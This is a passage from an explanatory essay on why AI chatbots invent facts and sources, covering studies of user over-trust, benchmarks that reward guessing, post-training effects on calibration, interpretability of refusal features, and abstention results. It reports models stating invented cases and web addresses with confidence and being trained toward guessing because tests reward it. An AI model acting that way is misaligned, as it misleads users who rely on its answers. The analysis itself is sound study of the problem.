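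Some people's ideas about chatbots resemble fiction, but not the trope of the reliable computer. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises a study by Rapp and colleagues of how users react when ChatGPT says something nonsensical. Those with a background in computer science, or a lot of practice with language models, treated it as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had done it of its own accord, which they found uncanny and which made them afraid of AI in general. Their reaction is much closer to how an audience reacts to HAL than to how the crew of the *Enterprise* treats its computer.

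### Distrusting AI and using it anyway

Americans say in polls that they don't have great confidence in chatbots, even though nearly half think a chatbot looks up the exact answer. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 American adults in August 2025, the same month as the Searchlight survey. Among those who had seen AI summaries in search results, about half had at least some trust in the information, but only 6 percent trusted it a lot, and 46 percent had little or no trust in it.

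Another poll makes the distrust look much greater. Talker Research reports that 86 percent of 1,200 American adults are "distrustful" of AI results. But it opens its article with a far weaker claim, that over eight in ten don't "fully trust" what AI tells them. People who don't fully trust their newspaper may still believe nearly everything in it.

More people are using generative AI. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports that 49 percent of American adults now use chatbots, up from 33 percent two years earlier, mainly to search for information. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers six countries, including Japan, Argentina and Britain. According to PPC Land, weekly use of generative AI in those countries rose from 18 to 34 percent in a year, while people remained sceptical about its role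 in journalism.

People can use a tool without relying on it, and pollsters seldom ask whether they check what they read. Morning Consult (2025) comes closest, finding that about 58 percent of American adults consult AI summaries in a typical online search and that 10 percent always read only the summary.

There is nothing irrational about using a source one doesn't fully trust. Say an answer has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, a wrong answer would waste 20 minutes, and checking takes 5 minutes. Not checking costs an average of

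0.10 × 20 = 2 minutes

so checking isn't worth the effort. If the answer is a case in a court filing, and a mistake could cost a lawyer 100 hours and a fine, the same 10 percent costs an average of 600 minutes, and the lawyer should obviously check. People ask chatbots mostly low-stakes questions, so they get plenty of practice at not checking, and may carry on in the same way when the stakes are higher.

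General distrust also doesn't help much with a particular answer. Someone who believes that one answer in ten is wrong still has to decide whether this one is, and most people are bad at that.

### Judging an answer by how it sounds

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. They used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and a version of GPT-4o for short trivia questions. For the multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, they showed the model its answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". Users don't normally see these probabilities.

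Each of the 301 American participants saw 40 questions with the model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the model's usual style.

If one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, guessing would identify the right one 50 percent of the time. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time, and people's confidence estimates only 59 to 60 percent. So the models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the people reading the text.

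People also thought the multiple-choice answers were more accurate than they were. With GPT-3.5, their confidence was off by an average of about 29 percentage points, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. The choice of questions may explain part of this. Steyvers and colleagues picked them to cover the range from low to high model confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55 percent right and PaLM 2 only 50 percent. Someone used to a chatbot that is mostly right would naturally guess too high. But the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

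In a second experiment, with 179 people, each explanation opened with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The explanations also came in three lengths: long (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short, and a bare answer of about nine words. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare answers, but they were no better at spotting errors in the long ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people were reading superficially and using length as a sign of accuracy.

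Fiction cannot explain these differences, because the same people, who had seen the same films, rated both the long and the short explanations. It could still explain why their confidence was high to begin with, since the experiment did not measure how much science fiction they had seen. But the experiment does show that length can increase people's trust in an answer without any influence from fiction. Schwartz may have trusted the *Varghese* opinion because it was long and detailed.

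When the text said "I am not sure", people's confidence fell considerably. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested many more phrases in a simulated trivia task that did not use real model output. They recorded how often people relied on an answer depending on how it began:

| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
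| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments for each phrase, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 4 and 96 percent is very large. "I would answer it's" doesn't express confidence, yet people relied on it as often as on "fairly sure". A chatbot that states an invented case without comment may therefore gain much of the trust it would get by sounding confident.

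Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2024 in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of an imaginary search engine powered by a language model. When its answers included phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people were less confident in the system and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This is a reason to doubt that Multivac's "INSUFFICIENT DATA" would be the best wording for a real product, though it doesn't prove that impersonal wording works less well.

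Knowing that a model is unsure helps people most when they can find a better answer themselves. Steyvers and colleagues also looked separately at the trials in the second experiment where the stated confidence happened to match the model's internal probability. In these trials, people were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, mostly because they lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions.

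These participants were sensible to follow the model. The lawyers, however, could look up a case and find out for certain whether it existed.

### Why the lawyers mentioned search engines

When Steven Schwartz and Michael Cohen explained their mistakes, both compared the chatbot to an improved search engine, and neither mentioned a film. This is only weak evidence against the influence of fiction, because people often don't know where they got an idea, and a lawyer facing a fine would have little reason to bring up *Star Trek* in front of a judge. But people do mention films when they have them in mind. Nine of Horstmann and Krämer's 13 students did, although they were talking about future robots and had nothing to lose.

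Their words also fit both explanations. Schwartz had used search engines and legal databases for decades, but none of them wrote arguments on request. The *Enterprise* computer could fairly be described as a "super search engine" that understands a question, searches everything and replies in prose. He could have got this idea from television or from the articles he said he had read on the benefits of AI. Companies also encourage such ideas. According to the Tech Policy Lab, Bender told *National Geographic* that they try to make their products seem more human-like.

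Schwartz went wrong less because he thought the machine knew everything than because he expected it to return nothing if it found nothing. He could have learned to expect this from Multivac or from a legal database, but the database is the more likely source because lawyers use one regularly at work. To show that fiction added anything, someone would have to compare people who had used databases equally often but had seen different amounts of science fiction.

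The search explanation can also account for changes since 2022. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran 24,000 queries in 243 countries and found that Google's AI summaries spread from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025. By February 2026, 60 percent of American adults said they read such summaries, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026). Many more people have therefore had the chance to mistake generated text for a search result. Courts also began to see many more invented cases, and old episodes of *Star Trek* cannot explain that increase because they did not change over the same period.

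Some lawyers filed cases that a chatbot had invented even though they knew chatbots do this. Neither films nor search habits explain that, and it looks more like automation bias. Time pressure probably contributed too, but the evidence for it is mainly excuses, such as Feldman's remark that he didn't have time to use a free database. Time pressure can explain why someone skips a check, but not why Schwartz, by his own account, still thought a case was real after searching for it and failing to find it. Lawyers were also busy long before 2022, and a rushed one may have cited a real case without reading it, but had no tool that would make one up.

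Fiction may have influenced the designers of these products more than their users. Google and Amazon both took the *Star Trek* computer as a model. In slides published by the University of Washington, Bender argues that using chatbots for search encourages people to accept answers as given, especially when the chatbot answers with "friendly authoritativeness". If she is right, a product modelled on the *Star Trek* computer could make even people who have never seen the show less likely to compare sources.

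## 2023 to 2026: teaching models to say they do not know

Multivac reports missing data because Asimov wrote it that way. Developers have to teach a language model to do the same in post-training, because pretraining only teaches it to admit ignorance about as often as the writers of its training text did. OpenAI's first attempt with ChatGPT made the model decline questions it could answer. Post-training made GPT-4, released in March 2023, more truthful but made the probabilities it assigned to its answers less reliable.

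### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits post-training with improving the model's factual accuracy. OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-4*, reports that the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, and did much better only after OpenAI trained it on human ratings. Raters can often recognise a popular myth and mark it down, which would help explain the improvement.

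OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration by giving it four-option multiple-choice questions and comparing the probability it gave each option with how often that option was right. Kalai and colleagues reprint the results from before and after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well. The base model was well calibrated, with an average gap between probability and accuracy of less than one percentage point. After reinforcement learning, the gap was about seven points.

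A simple case shows why this can happen. Suppose that on a certain kind of question option A is right 60 percent of the time and option B 40 percent, and the model has learned nothing that would tell the cases apart. If it picks A with probability x, its average score is

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x

The score is highest when x is 1, so reinforcement learning pushes the model toward picking A every time. Pretraining would have left x at 0.6, which matches the facts. In practice, developers usually limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model from its starting point, which may be why GPT-4's calibration got worse but did not collapse.

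Steyvers and colleagues found that post-trained chatbots, though overconfident, were still more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. So a model often has some of the information it needs to abstain, and the difficulty is getting it to act on that information.

### Why a test rewards guessing

Developers compare models by their scores on public tests. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued that nearly all of these tests make guessing the best policy. Suppose a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. A model that is 60 percent sure of an answer earns 0.6 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know." Guessing has the higher average score whenever the model has any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday at random.

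If two models have learned the same facts, but one abstains whenever it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will score higher. A developer who chooses between them by score will therefore release the one that makes things up.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten tests used in prominent model rankings in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included SWE-bench, in which models repair faulty software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. "I don't know" might get only a 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply containing invented facts could get a 5 or 6.

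Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, and in mid-2025 most had calibration errors above 70 percent. But Kalai and colleagues point out in *Nature* that calibration error doesn't measure confabulation, because a model that answers every question wrongly and states 0 percent confidence each time has no calibration error.

Researchers have published many tests for confabulation, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more will help, because a model that says it doesn't know gets a lower score on almost every other test. By contrast, they say a single test could stop chatbots from opening replies with "Certainly", since leaving out the word doesn't lower their scores elsewhere.

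The argument explains why developers have a reason to build models that guess, but it doesn't measure how much confabulation results from the tests. OpenAI concedes on its web page about the paper that tests do not directly cause the errors. The tests affect which methods and versions developers choose, and developers can choose differently. In 2025, OpenAI released a small model that abstained on half the questions in a test where an earlier model had hardly ever abstained, although the main rankings still gave no credit for abstaining.

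### Stating the cost of an error

Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for each question state a confidence target, t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess is worth on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. For the model that is 60 percent sure, the result depends on the target:

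| Confidence target | Cost of an error | Average value of guessing | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 version of the paper lists a penalty of 2 for wrong answers at the 75 percent confidence target, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version. With a penalty of 2, guessing would raise a model's expected score whenever its confidence was above 67 percent.

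The American SAT and several Indian entrance exams have penalized wrong answers, and Watson's buzzer threshold was a response to a similar penalty. Students in those exams know the penalty, but tests for language models have mostly left it out of the instructions. The winner then depends on the penalty the testers happened to choose, with a higher one favoring more cautious models. If the instructions state a confidence target, a single model can do best at every target by abstaining exactly when its chance of being right falls below it. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration". The model only has to decide whether to answer, not state a probability.

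They also acknowledge that tests without a stated target are closer to real use. People rarely tell a chatbot how bad a wrong answer would be compared with how good a right one would be. The model often has to work out from the question whether a mistake would embarrass someone at a pub quiz or lose them a court case.

### A switch that responds to familiar names

A model can abstain at the right moments only if something in it distinguishes facts it has learned from facts it hasn't. Researchers have looked for this distinction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They train a second network to split the activations into "features", patterns each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as the name of a city.

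In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues examined Google's Gemma 2 models using the names of films, cities, songs and athletes. They found some features that responded to names the model could recall facts about, and others that responded to names it couldn't. When they changed the strength of these features, the assistant version of the model would refuse questions about well-known names or invent details about unknown ones, depending on the feature. The researchers had found the features in the base model, so post-training seems to have used a signal that pretraining had already produced.

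*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when someone asks the model a question. When the question is about Michael Jordan, the familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the refusal, and the model answers "basketball". When it is about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, nothing suppresses the refusal, and the model answers that it has no record of him. When the researchers suppressed the refusal themselves, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

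The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the facts are missing. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known computer scientist, and told the model to reply "Unknown" if it didn't know one. It named a famous image recognition paper by other people. The researchers think the model had seen Karpathy's name often enough to suppress the refusal but had not learned what he wrote.

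The lookup machine prints "no record" because it has searched for the birthday and found none. Haiku's default refusal resembles that reply, but the main difference is that Haiku's refusal depends largely on whether the name is familiar. An invented court case usually consists of familiar parts, such as an airline and a federal court, so a similar mechanism may have helped produce *Varghese*. This is a guess, because nobody has traced that answer through the model that wrote it.

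Both studies have limits. The Gemma models are small, and Haiku was Anthropic's smaller model at the time. The Anthropic researchers also write that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Familiarity also can't explain every false answer. The models Hu and colleagues tested confused pairs of similar scientists. When both are as famous as Einstein and Fermi, a mechanism that detects unfamiliar names would not prevent the mistake. But Hu and colleagues tested only the models' behaviour, not their internal workings. Their mathematical account also assumes that the details in the question do not shift the model's preference between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the error they want to explain.

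### Training a model to abstain

It is hard to teach a model by example to say it doesn't know, because the people who write the examples can't see which facts the model has learned, as OpenAI noted when it launched ChatGPT. Fine-tuning a model on facts that are new to it can also raise its rate of confabulation after first lowering it, as happened in experiments by Gekhman and others that Kalai and colleagues cite.

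One solution is to test the model before writing the examples. Meta described this method for its Llama 3 models in 2024. A program takes a passage from the pretraining text and has the model write a factual question about it, then answer the question several times without the passage. The program compares these answers with the passage. If the model keeps giving specific but wrong answers, the program writes a refusal and adds it to the training examples, so the model learns to decline questions it has failed.

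Another approach is to change the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues have the model state a confidence q, between 0 and 1, with each answer. The reward is

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer

−q² for a wrong one

Take the model with a 60 percent chance of being right again. If it claims to be certain, it earns 1 point for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one, for an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it states 60 percent, it earns 0.84 or loses 0.36, and the average is

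0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36

No other value of q gives a higher average. More generally, a model that has probability p of being right does best by stating p, which earns it an average of p². It therefore still gains by finding better answers, while giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating no confidence in it earns an average of zero. Damani and colleagues report that this reward made models much better calibrated without making them less accurate, while the usual reward for right answers made calibration worse.

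When a model states its confidence, each user can decide how much confidence is enough. But this only helps people who pay attention to it, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer from those who ignore warnings. Reporting a number can also sound absurd, as in the 2025 version's example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

### Giving the model documents to read

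Retrieval, the method behind the legal research products, gives the model documents to work from in addition to what it learned in training. If a document gives someone's birthday, that date becomes far more probable than the other 364, even if the birthday appeared only once in the training text or not at all. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced confabulation.

The typical error then changes from an invented source to a real one that doesn't support the claim, as the tests of those legal products showed. Mohsin and colleagues list other weak points: the search may rank the wrong documents first, the input can hold only a limited amount of text, and the answer may be only loosely based on the passages. They argue that searching more widely doesn't necessarily help, because the useful passage then competes with more irrelevant ones.

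When a search finds nothing useful, a language model can still write an answer from what it learned in training. Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary grading rewards this. Searching also doesn't help much with tasks such as counting the letters in a word, which require no outside information.

Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested how well chatbots with web search recognise a failed search. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar gave eight chatbots excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that returned the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. The chatbots answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of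 its answers, and never declined to answer. More than half of the replies from Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok 3 contained web addresses that were invented or didn't work.

This test shows that retrieval doesn't always prevent invented sources either. But it dates from March 2025, and the task was to identify an article from an excerpt. Search engines are especially good at that, and most people seldom ask a chatbot to do it.

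### Two small models from OpenAI

OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single right answer. One asks in which years a man with the very long name of Antonio de Padua María Severino López de Santa Anna y Pérez de Lebrón was vice president. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues compared two small models on it, the new gpt-5-thinking-mini and the older o4-mini:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
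|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, answered slightly more questions correctly, so it ranks higher on accuracy alone, but it also gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When the newer model answered, it was right about 46 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for o4-mini. This is a large improvement, but more than half of the newer model's answers were still wrong. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, the newer model would score −4 points per hundred questions and the older one −51. A program that always printed "I don't know" would score 0, higher than either model.

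The questions are unusually hard. OpenAI's researchers chose them partly because GPT-4 models had got them wrong, so these percentages are much higher than the error rates people would see on everyday questions.

### Larger models in 2026

For the *Nature* version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to four larger models in February 2026. They also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers a question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise, the model abstains. The method relies on invented details often changing between attempts, as when DeepSeek gave three different birthdays for Kalai.

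The paper reports the models' accuracy and also their scores with one point off for each error. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share of wrong answers, and the rest are abstentions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with check | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| GPT-5, with check | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
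| Grok 4, with check | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with check | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Without the check, only Claude abstained often. Kalai and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison of the four models, because they used each model's default settings and did not adjust for cost.

The check removed a third of Claude's errors and about two thirds of the other models' errors. Some remain because the check can't catch an error that a model makes both times. It also takes three calls to the model instead of one.

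In a second round, the instructions stated the penalty for a wrong answer. With a one-point penalty, all four models scored better than when the penalty was not stated, and GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question. The models can evidently adjust how readily they answer, but they don't adjust enough. With a three-point penalty, all four had negative scores before the check. This means that fewer than 75 percent of the answers they gave were right, although answering was worthwhile only when they were more than 75 percent likely to be right. They also scored below zero with a nine-point penalty.

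Some public tests now penalise errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced one called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on subjects including law, health and software. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and an abstention leaves the score unchanged. Scores are scaled to range from −100 to 100. At launch, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

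Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, so it measures how often a model answers anyway when it lacks the right answer. The website Live in the Future gives rates of 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, all from the first half of 2026. These figures are secondhand, and the site makes an arithmetic mistake in interpreting them, so they are only a rough guide.

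Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. The first gets 43 of the other 50 wrong and abstains on 7, a rate of 86 percent. The second gets 18 wrong and abstains on 32, a rate of 36 percent. The second is the safer source, although a ranking by accuracy would put them level.

However, a model with a higher hallucination rate doesn't necessarily give more false answers. Calculated the same way from the SimpleQA results, the rate would be about 97 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 48 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini almost never admitted that it didn't know, but it gave slightly fewer wrong answers overall because it got many more questions right.

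### The answers a cautious model withholds

A model that abstains more also withholds some answers that would have been right. In the *Nature* experiment, the consistency check lowered the four models' accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points. For each right answer lost, it prevented about two to four wrong ones. This is worthwhile if an error does at least as much harm as a right answer does good, but on an ordinary test it only lowers the model's score.

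Kalai and colleagues also repeated the comparison of OpenAI's two small models, first with the plain questions and then with instructions to always give a best guess:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, so its lower accuracy on the plain questions came from abstaining, not from having learned less. Guessing gave it 5.8 more right answers per hundred questions and 55.9 more wrong ones. Only about one in eleven of the answers it had withheld would have been right, so withholding them was sensible for most purposes.

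Claude Opus 4.5 lost more accuracy by abstaining. When it was told to always guess, its accuracy rose from 37 to 46 percent. It had abstained on about a third of the plain questions, so it would have answered roughly a quarter of those correctly.

Whether a quarter is too many depends on what the user can do with a doubtful answer. Someone who can't check it is probably better off without an answer that is wrong three times in four. But a lawyer with access to a legal database can look up a suggested case in minutes. Four suggestions could save hours of searching even if only one is real, provided the model presents them as guesses so that the lawyer knows to check them. The lawyer would lose that lead if the model said only "I don't know."
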